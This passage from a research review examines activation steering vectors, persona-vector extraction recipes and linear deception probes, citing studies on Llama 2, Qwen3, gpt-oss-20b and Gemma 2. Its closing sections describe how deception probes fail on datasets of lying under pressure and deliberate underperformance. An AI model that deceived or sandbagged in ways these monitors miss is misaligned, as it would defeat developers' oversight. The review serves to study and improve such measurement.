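In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested many more models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied methods related to trait vectors. A function vector, for example, condenses worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into one vector that should make the model do the task without seeing any examples. They compared the accuracy this vector gave with the accuracy the model reached when shown five worked examples. With the settings from the original work on function vectors, the vector recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search over settings, the figure was 52%. These results show that a steering method can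 work in one model and fail in a similar one, so findings on Llama 2 may not apply to other models. Da Silva and colleagues scored each task as a whole, so their results don't show how steering effects vary between inputs.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) is the closest test to the original on newer models. It used the same slope on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Steerability still varied between datasets, and it was higher where the activations for matching and non-matching answers were further apart relative to their scatter (a correlation of 0.76 over all models). But each slope was fitted to a dataset's average logit difference, which would give the invented poem and tax questions a single slope of 0.6, so the results can't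 show how many questions were anti-steerable.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated about 1.4 million steered free-text responses, using 150 concepts, 50 everyday prompts and three models of roughly two to three billion parameters. The concepts ranged from formatting, such as using emojis, to personas, such as a caring peer. A judge model labeled each response under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the response no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful if it included the concept and still made sense. They left out cases where the model showed the concept without steering. On a sample of 600 responses, the judge agreed well with three human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

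Mean-difference vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are low partly because they appear to cover all 45 steering strengths tested, many too weak or too strong to work. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, while over-steering kept increasing. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. A strength that worked on one prompt could therefore produce text without the concept, or nonsense, on another.

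The outcomes were also fairly predictable. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations during the first few tokens of a response to predict which of the three labels the full response would get. On concepts not in its training data, its macro-F1 score was about 0.7 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the three labels, where 1 is perfect). So in free text too, much of the variation reflects differences in the model's state that a researcher can detect before the response is finished.

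The three labels don't include one for reversed effects, the most important case for comparison with Llama 2. If steering toward flattery made a response more frank, the judge would label it under-steered, just like a response that hadn't changed. The two 2026 studies therefore show that steering is still uneven in newer small models, in free text as well as multiple choice, but they don't show whether the vectors still reverse on about a third of inputs.

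### Consequences for trait readings

The spread in steering effects is not an error bar for trait readings, because steerability depends on how the later layers respond when the activation changes. Write $g$ for the list of rates at which the logit difference changes with each entry of the activation, on a particular question. For small strengths,

$$m(\alpha) \approx m(0) + \alpha \, (g \cdot v)$$

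so the slope is about $g \cdot v$, while the reading is $a \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. The activation $a$ doesn't appear in the slope, except that $g$ may differ from one activation to another.

Suppose the sycophancy vector is (3, 4), and the activation is (4, 4) on both the poem question and the tax question. Both readings are 28/5 = 5.6. If $g$ is (0.4, 0.2) on the poem question, the slope is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. If $g$ is (0.4, −0.5) on the tax question, the slope is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8. The steering effects then have opposite signs even though the readings are identical. Shafran and Geva found that the directions to which a model's output is most sensitive change with the context, which suggests that $g$ does vary in this way. To learn how much readings vary, researchers have to measure them directly by projecting activations from many inputs onto the vector.

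The spread matters more when a developer uses a change in the reading to predict a change in behavior. Suppose an update moves the activation by half the length of the vector, forward on the poem question and backward on the tax question. The reading rises by 2.5 on the poem question and falls by 2.5 on the tax question, so the average doesn't change. But the chatbot becomes more sycophantic on both, because the logit difference rises by about 1.0 on the poem question (0.5 × 2.0) and by about 0.4 on the tax question (−0.5 × −0.8). This calculation assumes that the update left the later layers alone. Real updates usually change these layers too, which makes it even harder to predict behavior from the reading.

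Braun projected the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto each steering vector. The two groups had clearly separate readings on the datasets that steered best, but their readings overlapped considerably on those that steered worst. For the behaviors that steer poorly, a reading would therefore often not show whether an answer exhibits the behavior. When many inputs are anti-steerable, there is reason to check whether the vector can separate labeled examples of the trait before using it to compare two versions of a chatbot.

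## Traits on which steering vectors fail

Steering fails on almost every input for some traits, and the reasons vary. The vector may have no effect at any strength. The model may already show the trait so strongly that its score cannot rise. It may refuse to write examples of the trait, leaving researchers without the contrast needed to build a vector. Or one name may cover several behaviors that the model represents in different directions, and the average of those directions may represent none of the behaviors well. These causes have different consequences for a developer who wants to measure the trait, but a steering test alone often can't tell them apart.

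### Ceilings and resistance

If a judge's score stays flat as the steering strength rises, the vector may be useless or the trait may already be at its ceiling. Steering in the negative direction helps tell these apart. Feng and colleagues steered with their ten personality vectors in both directions, and the table gives the judge's scores for four of them on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
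|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Subtracting the calmness vector lowers the calmness score by 41 points, so the vector does affect behavior, though a developer who tried only positive strengths might conclude that it does nothing. The self-interest score has plenty of room to rise but gains only 13 points. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because developers presumably discourage carelessness too, and its score rose from 2.8 to 83.8 at a strength of 1.

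A ceiling is a smaller problem for reading a trait than for steering it. The projection could still fall if an update made the chatbot less calm. It also has no upper limit, so it might differ between two versions that the judge scores at 96, although the developer would need a finer behavioral test to learn whether one version was actually calmer.

### The 53-trait inventory

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest survey of persona vectors so far, covering 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits fall into four domains: talking to someone who wants psychological help, teaching young children, carrying out tasks as an agent, and a generic group including evil, sycophancy and humor. They steered at several layers with strengths from 0 to 2.5, and gpt-oss-20b scored the responses from 0 to 100.

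Each label depends on two numbers. The baseline $B_t$ is the average score for trait $t$ without steering. The gain $\Delta_t$ is the average rise in score at the highest strength,

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|L_t|} \sum_{\ell \in L_t} \left( s_{t,\ell,2.5} - s_{t,\ell,0} \right)$$

where $L_t$ is the set of layers tested and $s_{t,\ell,\alpha}$ is the average score when steering at layer $\ell$ with strength $\alpha$. The three labels are:

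- **Natural:** the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- **Steerable:** the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score trends upward with strength at one layer or more.
- **Intractable:** the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the procedure gives no usable contrast.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
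|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The gpt-oss-20b column adds up to 52 because it leaves out evil, for which the model wrote no examples. Most traits that didn't steer were at a ceiling. The traits at a ceiling tended to be ones that developers train for, such as resourcefulness and empathy. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results rated seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models.

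The largest increases were in traits that a well-behaved chatbot should lack. Hyperbole rose by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, hallucination by 39 in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss-20b. Steering worked on sycophancy in both models, which is encouraging for developers who want to check a chatbot for flattery.

The labels "natural" and "intractable" don't reliably show whether a vector works. A natural trait may lack a working vector, because Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer with negative strengths. Its vector may even work backward. Humor counts as natural in gpt-oss-20b, but steering toward it lowered the humor score by 27 points on average. "Intractable" covers both refusals and vectors with little effect. A trait with a good vector can also get this label, because the gain is averaged over layers. If steering raised a low score by 40 points at one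 of five layers and did nothing at the others, the gain would be 8 and the trait would count as intractable.

Zeng and colleagues found that moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 labels per model. They acknowledge that gpt-oss-20b graded its own responses. On three traits, its scores for a different model followed much the same curves as GPT-4.1-mini's scores.

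### Recovering a refused trait

gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil responses, which stopped Zeng and colleagues from building a vector but didn't show that the model lacked a direction for evil. They then used a publicly available variant fine-tuned to put completing a request ahead of honesty and consent. Its responses averaged 55.6 for evil under evil instructions and 3.8 under the opposite instructions, so the usual recipe gave a vector. Adding this vector to the original gpt-oss-20b at layer 14, with a strength of 2.5, brought the average evil score to 61.6.

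The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum of about 48.6 possible for scores between 0 and 100 with that average. Most responses must therefore have scored as either very evil or hardly evil. In some of the remaining refusals, the model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, that it was heading toward harmful content, and then changed course.

This recovery is good evidence that extraction can fail because of the recipe. It is weaker evidence that the vector is specific to evil, because Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with random vectors of the same length. They also used the vector only for steering. Before measuring with it, a researcher would have to check that it separates evil text from harmless text in the original model, since fine-tuning may have changed how the variant represents evil.

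### Writing styles, new tasks and combinations

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, from bullet points to sarcasm, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed the style most strongly while keeping the text coherent. They scored the results with the same judge and kind of question they had used in the search, so these scores are close to a best case.

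Even so, some vectors barely produced the style or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten best styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and the third person were among the ten worst in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect a whole response. The part about whole responses fits the results poorly, because steering worked well for rhetorical questions and capitals, which affect only parts of a response, and badly for the third person, which affects all of it.

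Subbiah and colleagues next used the tuned vectors to steer the models as they wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style improved. The judge and the scoring scale changed along with the task, so some of the apparent loss may come from the scoring. They warn that vectors may also be unreliable for monitoring text that differs from the extraction examples. This concern is reasonable, but their experiments tested steering and did not test monitoring.

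Combining vectors caused further losses. With two at once, the average style score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods produced none of the requested styles on average. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also reports that simply adding personality vectors together made the text incoherent before the personality changed much.

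Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of their generic traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both scored more than 20 points lower than they had alone in the other 40. Those 40 pairs all combined two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcasm.

Reading a trait adds nothing to the activations, so it can't cause a collapse, but it can still mix up traits whose vectors overlap. The vectors in the 40 collapsing pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24. If an update moved the activations by 10 along one of two vectors with that similarity, the reading on the other would rise by 2.4 even if that vector's trait had not separately changed.

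### One name for several behaviors

Sycophancy can mean praising a user's poem or agreeing with a user's politics, and a model need not represent these in the same way. Braun's thesis on Llama 2 offers a way to detect such a mixture. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the activations for the matching and non-matching answers on question $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of the $\delta_i$. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector:

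$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Agreement is 1 if every difference points the same way. Braun found that, across 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Suppose flattering answers differ from frank ones by (4, 0.9) on questions about poems and by (−4, 0.9) on questions about politics. Each difference has a length of 4.1. If the extraction set has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the first entries cancel in the average and the vector is (0, 0.9), with a length of 0.9. The average length of the differences is then about 4.6 times the length of the vector.

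Braun calculated this ratio on real activations. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length $c$, the ratio is simply $1/A$, because

$$\lVert v \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \cdot v = c \, \lVert v \rVert \, A$$

and so $c / \lVert v \rVert = 1/A$. The lengths do vary, but not by much within a dataset. A ratio of 2 then corresponds to an agreement of 0.5, or a typical angle of 60 degrees between a difference and the vector, and a ratio of 4 to an angle of about 76 degrees. Even the best vectors are therefore rough summaries of the individual differences. But 500 differences in unrelated directions would give a ratio of about √500, or 22, so a ratio somewhat above 4 still leaves a shared component.

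The mix of extraction questions also matters. If 80% of them were about poems, the vector would be (2.4, 0.9). A chatbot that began to flatter users about their poems would move by (4, 0.9), and its reading would rise by 4.1. A chatbot that began to agree with their politics would move by (−4, 0.9), and its reading would fall by 3.4 even though it had become more sycophantic. With the evenly mixed vector, the reading would rise by 0.9 in both cases, which is the right direction but could be too small to notice.

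Conversely, several trait names can describe one behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) concludes that its five traits are a single "agency axis". A developer who measured five such traits could mistake one change for five separate ones.

### Separation along the vector

Low agreement doesn't always mean that a trait is a mixture, because each difference also contains details of its own question. These details do little harm to a reading if they lie at right angles to the vector. Braun's other predictor of steerability puts a number on how far apart the two groups' readings are along the vector. It is the discriminability index,

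$$d' = \frac{\lvert \bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_- \rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average readings for matching and non-matching answers, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. In other words, $d'$ is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. The original chatbot vector, (3, 4), had average readings of 7.8 for flattering responses and 2.8 for frank ones. With variances of 9 and 1 in the two entries, the readings have a standard deviation of about 1.97, so $d'$ is 5/1.97, or about 2.5.

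For the evenly mixed sycophancy vector, the gap is 0.9. If the readings in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, $d'$ is 3 and the AUROC is about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 0.9, $d'$ is 1 and the AUROC is about 0.76. Directional agreement is 0.22 in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart.

Braun found that steering effects were also larger and more consistent when $d'$ was higher. He and four colleagues had reported both predictors earlier, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Bhattarai and Alhanai found a link between separation and steerability in newer models that remained after they controlled for major confounders. These are correlations, and Braun suggests that a coherent linear representation of the behavior may cause both good separation and good steering.

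### Screening a trait before reading it

A full sweep of layers and strengths took Zeng and colleagues up to about 13 GPU-hours per trait, so they proposed a faster screen. It scores the model's ordinary responses to 20 to 40 questions. The trait is labeled natural if the average score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples, and steerable otherwise. The screen matched the full sweep on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

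Some of this agreement is built in, because the labels are defined partly by the baseline score. By design, the screen also can't identify a vector that has no effect even though the model writes good examples. It is useful for finding ceilings and refusals, but it doesn't test whether a vector can measure anything.

Directional agreement is easy to calculate, since it needs only the activations already collected for the vector. But it can be misleading for persona vectors, where one side of each contrast follows an instruction to show the trait. When Braun compared prompt types, adding instructions made the activation differences agree more closely but didn't make steering more reliable. The shared instruction probably contributes a similar difference to every pair, whatever the trait. A developer could learn more by calculating agreement between different kinds of question, such as those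 about poems and those about politics.

The $d'$ index is the most direct check because it uses the reading itself. It needs labeled examples that were not used to build the vector, or chance will inflate it. Suppose two groups of $n$ activations come from the same distribution, which varies equally in $D$ independent directions. Their averages will still differ slightly, and a vector built from them will point along that difference. On the same examples, $d'$ will be about $\sqrt{2D/n}$. With 60 directions and 50 examples in each group, that is about 1.5, which looks like moderate separation, but the vector would not separate new examples. Braun calculated $d'$ on training examples, although with 500 in each group and the same 60 directions, the chance value would be only about 0.5.

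### Reading a trait that does not steer

A trait can be readable from a model's activations even when steering doesn't change it, because the reading doesn't depend on how later layers respond. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found this in medical language models, where a probe could detect a type of error from the activations but adding a fixed vector did not correct it. The probe's confidence on a case was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

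The paper's explanation is that 88% of the signal distinguishing the failures was shared with computation the model needed for its task. Removing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The readings were still useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer. However, these errors were on medical questions, and character traits may behave differently.

Braun's thesis reports a similar result, but only a test on new examples could show whether the trait was readable. On a dataset that steered poorly, where the readings of the two groups overlapped, two kinds of trained classifier found directions that separated the groups with little or no overlap. However, he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and then plotted those same activations. With fewer points than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate two groups perfectly,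 even if the labels are random.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fitted directions for five broad personality traits to questionnaire items, then tested them on new material by projecting the activations for adjectives associated with each trait onto them. The directions separated adjectives for the high end of a trait from those for the low end, most clearly in the middle to late layers. This is evidence that the directions capture the meaning of trait words, which a model can represent without having the traits itself.

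*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robotics paper, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on new examples of the kind used to train it, from strong decodability, a stricter standard where the same probe still works after researchers deliberately change the inputs. A probe for the position of a red mug might pass the weak test by always giving the position of the only mug it had seen. Checking a flattery probe on responses that differ in length but not in flattery tests strong decodability.

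## How the choice of extraction prompts changes the vector

A flattery vector picks up response length only if the prompts tend to elicit flattering responses that are longer than the frank ones. Two developers could therefore measure the same chatbot with different vectors and call both results sycophancy. If they follow the same extraction recipe but draw different questions, their vectors differ through sampling error, which shrinks as they add questions. If they follow different recipes, adding questions would make each estimate more precise, but the two vectors would still point in different directions.

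### Sampling error within one recipe

In his thesis on Llama 2, Braun tested how many contrastive pairs a vector needs. He built a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviors. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and calculated the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviors, the average similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Behaviors that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs.

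These cosines are somewhat too high as a guide to repeated extraction, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. The ratio from the previous section gives a rough correction. Write $r$ for the average length of the individual activation differences divided by the length of their mean, which was near 2 for the most steerable behaviors and above 4 for the least. If the differences scatter over many directions, a vector from $n$ of the 500 pairs has a cosine with the reference of about

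$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (r^2 - 1)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{500}\right)}}$$

For $r = 4$ and $n = 150$ this is 0.97, in line with Braun's results. Two developers who each drew their own $n$ pairs would get vectors with a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + (r^2 - 1)/n}$$

which is 0.91 for the same values. With 250 pairs, the number Braun used in his other experiments, it is 0.94 for $r = 4$ and 0.99 for $r = 2$. Sampling error is modest at this size, provided that the pairs are independent.

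In the persona-vector recipe they are not independent, because many pairs share an instruction. Karny and colleagues combined 40 questions with only five pairs of instructions, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five. If the wording of an instruction affects the activations, more questions won't average that effect away. With $K$ instruction pairs and $Q$ questions, the squared error of the vector is roughly

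$$\frac{\tau_I^2}{K} + \frac{\tau_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\tau_R^2}{KQ}$$

where $\tau_I^2$, $\tau_Q^2$ and $\tau_R^2$ are the variances due to the instruction, the question and everything else.

Suppose the true difference has length 1 and all three variances are 1. With five instruction pairs and 20 questions, the squared error is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26. If a developer repeated the extraction with the same instructions and 20 new questions, the cosine between the old and new vectors would be 1.2/1.26, or 0.95, and the developer might conclude that the vector was stable. If the developer also used new instructions, the cosine would be 1/1.26, or 0.79.

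Braun found that, for two kinds of prompt that included an instruction, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviors. The shared instruction probably accounts for part of this agreement, but a test that only resamples pairs can't measure how much.

### Seven prompt types for one behavior

Braun built the seven types of prompt by combining one or more of three parts: an answer already filled in at the end, an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and five examples that showed or avoided it. For each behavior and prompt type, he built one vector from 250 pairs. He recorded the activation at the answer token if the prompt ended with an answer, and otherwise at the last token before the model would give one.

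Cosines between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two prompt types were compared. They were highest, at 0.61 to 0.86, among the three types that filled in the answer and also added an instruction, examples or both. Braun explains the low values by saying that choosing an answer and continuing after one involve different computations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three types without an answer all use the activation at the same position, and their cosines with one another were only 0.32 to 0.44. Sampling error can't explain such low values either, since the vectors from two of those three types settled after ten pairs, so the types were estimating different directions.

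A steering test would hardly have revealed this, because the seven types steered about equally well on average. For every type, between 29% and 43% of questions were anti-steerable. The types differed in which questions responded, and the vector from five examples alone had negative rank correlations with many of the others. Braun concludes that the prompts give different linear approximations of the same behavior, and that how well a behavior steers depends mostly on how the model represents it. That fits his steering results, although they come from one model. He also tested every vector on prompts of the type that only fills in the answer, which he notes may favor vectors built from such prompts.

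The angle between two vectors directly affects how much their readings differ. Let $u$ and $w$ be sycophancy vectors from two recipes, each rescaled to length 1, with cosine $c$. If an update moves the average activation by 1 along $u$, the reading on $u$ rises by 1 and the reading on $w$ rises by $c$, which is between 0.07 and 0.86 over Braun's range. At the low end, one developer would report a clear rise in sycophancy while another might see almost none.

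Even when $u$ and $w$ have a high cosine $c$, a change can affect the reading on one and not the other. A change at right angles to $u$ leaves the reading on $u$ the same, but it can move the reading on $w$ by up to $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times the change's length. For $c = 0.86$, that is 0.51, or about half.

Nor does the cosine settle how well two sets of readings agree across many responses, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ describes that variation, the correlation between the two readings is

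$$\rho = \frac{u^\top \Sigma \, w}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma \, u)(w^\top \Sigma \, w)}}$$

which equals the cosine only in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in every direction. Take $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w = (0.6, -0.8)$, whose cosine is −0.28. If the first entry has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1, the readings have a correlation of 8.36/9.64, or 0.87. Now take $u = (0.96, 0.28)$ and $w = (0.96, -0.28)$, whose cosine is 0.84, and swap the variances. The correlation is −0.36. Braun's cosines are therefore a reason for concern about trait readings but not a measurement of their disagreement. To measure it, a developer would have to project the same responses onto both vectors.

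### Persona vectors from new formats and judges

Braun's vectors come from multiple-choice answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared different prompts for extracting an "evil" persona vector from OLMo-3-7B. They used the base model, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant, so they could not simply instruct it to be evil. Their usual prompts describe a malicious character called Alex and ask how he would act in some situation. They also tried having the model continue a conversation involving Alex, and having it continue a story.

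The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, but each vector raised the evil score, by an average of 10 to 13 points out of 100 over tests in the three formats. The kinds of evil in the steered text differed. With the vector from descriptions, more of the evil responses were attacks by someone whose pride had been challenged. With the vector from conversations, more of them justified harm by a moral ideal, and very few involved cruelty for pleasure. The cosines were also below 0.5 on a second model, Apertus-8B. The overall mix of evils was similar there, except that the vector from conversations brought out more cruelty for pleasure and more wounded pride.

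Sampling error may have contributed to the low cosines. Only 14% of the pairs from conversations passed the judge's filter, compared with 28% from stories and 72% from descriptions. If each recipe began with about 100 pairs, the conversation vector would be an average over about 14 pairs. By the same reasoning as before, with $r = 4$, vectors from 14 and 72 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.63 even if they estimated the same direction. The observed cosines are lower, so the format probably matters too.

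The choice of judge made much less difference to the vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept the prompts and thresholds the same. The cosine between the two versions of the evil vector was 0.99 for descriptions, 0.98 for stories and 0.93 for conversations, the format with the fewest surviving responses. With the usual recipe, the cosines for sycophancy, impoliteness and humor were also at least 0.93. The judge mattered more for the behavioral scores. Steering conversations with the vector from conversations raised the evil score by 19 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and by 46 with DeepSeek. The two tests used slightly different vectors, but with a cosine of 0.93, that difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

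Feng and colleagues varied the model that writes the contrastive prompts. When a Qwen model of about one billion parameters wrote them, steering with the resulting vectors gave Llama-3-8B an average score of 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 when Llama was prompted to have the personality. A small model can therefore write prompts that are good enough for steering. This doesn't show that prompts from different models are interchangeable for measurement, because vectors that steer equally well can give different readings.

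Random seeds can also matter. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that extracts several vectors for separate concepts, and compares two runs with different seeds. On a safety dataset, both runs gave vectors for themes such as hacking, explosives and misinformation, but the number of vectors and the breadth of each concept differed. A developer tracking one of these narrower vectors could find that the next run had split it in two or merged it with another.

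### Nine recipes for risk-taking

The recipes so far differ in how they present a behavior to the model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, changed the source of the contrast itself. They built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways, in four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters:

- Two recipes used instructions for a specific game, such as to flip as many cards as possible.
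- Two used the model's own choices in the game and involved no written description of risk-taking.
- Three used descriptions of people who like risk. One of these was a persona vector, averaged over the model's own responses.
- Two used a broad personality profile that never mentioned risk.

They steered each model with each vector, then measured its behavior in two games and its self-reports on two questionnaires designed for people. In the games, a player collects rewards by flipping cards or pumping up a balloon, and loses by going too far. They also steered with random directions of matching size, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. The table shows how many combinations of recipe, model and test had such an effect.

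| Source of the contrast | Behavior | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of people and personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Vectors extracted from descriptions changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played, while vectors extracted from the models' own choices changed how they played but not what they reported. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern. The directions that changed behavior were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part of each vector that it shared with the other group, the vector kept 92% to 102% of its effect.

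Vectors from the task instructions seem to affect both outcomes, but much of their effect on behavior came from something other than risk. Removing directions for surface features of the task, such as a preference for larger quantities, left only 32% of that effect (confidence interval 18% to 47%). Vectors from the models' own choices kept just 7% of their effect when applied to the other game.

This experiment tested steering, so it doesn't show which recipe would best measure risk-taking. But it makes Braun's finding that different vectors steer about equally well less reassuring. Many of his test questions ask whether the model would make a certain statement, which is closer to a questionnaire than to a game, so his seven types might have differed more on a test of what the model does. The same possibility applies to a sycophancy vector built from descriptions of sycophantic people.

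### Instruction pairs in deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, estimated which parts of the recipe for a probe that detects deception matter most. They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model.

Their method resembles the one for persona vectors. They instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then give it the same factual statement under both instructions and train a classifier to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Their standard version leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so the classifier can't learn whether the statement turned out to be true and has to rely on what the instruction changed.

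They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. To compare their influence, they used an analysis of variance. For one factor, such as the layer, the share of variance is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j (\bar{y}_j - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average over all probes, and $\bar{y}_j$ is the average over the $n_j$ probes that share option $j$. If every layer gave the same average AUROC, the layer's share would be zero. The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

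| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The instruction pair dominates in both the 9-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model, which is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one of them. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject of the statement. The small share for the training facts is consistent with this, but it would also be small if the probes had learned some other effect of the instruction, such as playing a role.

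These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 new instruction pairs, some for specific kinds of deception such as bluffing and forgery, and others that reworded the general contrast. Seven were controls about behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking. A more varied set of prompts has a larger share. If the instruction pairs had differed half as much in their effect on AUROC, their variance would have been a quarter as large and their share about 38%. The researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the layer's 2.7% share is not a general estimate of how much the layer matters.

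The analysis also concerns detection accuracy, not the scores themselves. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, so adding 10 to all of a probe's scores would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin a comparison with another probe's scores. Two probes could also have the same AUROC while making mistakes on different responses. The 71% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the variation in a sycophancy reading comes from the extraction instructions. That share could be higher or lower, and researchers would have to calculate it from readings of the same chatbot under many recipes.

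### The best instruction pair for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues next kept the layer, facts and tokens the same and tested different instruction pairs on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. The default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. An all-purpose pair, chosen by comparing candidates on 150 held-out responses, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from those written for specific kinds of deception, raised the average to 0.797.

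The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Default pair | Best pair for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| A game of convincing others | 0.984 | 0.985 |

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing: on that dataset, the default probe gave an honest response a higher deception score than a deceptive one about 63% of the time. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the truthful response as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that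 the default probe may react to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. A developer who tracked honesty with this probe could record a rise in deception because the model had become more truthful.

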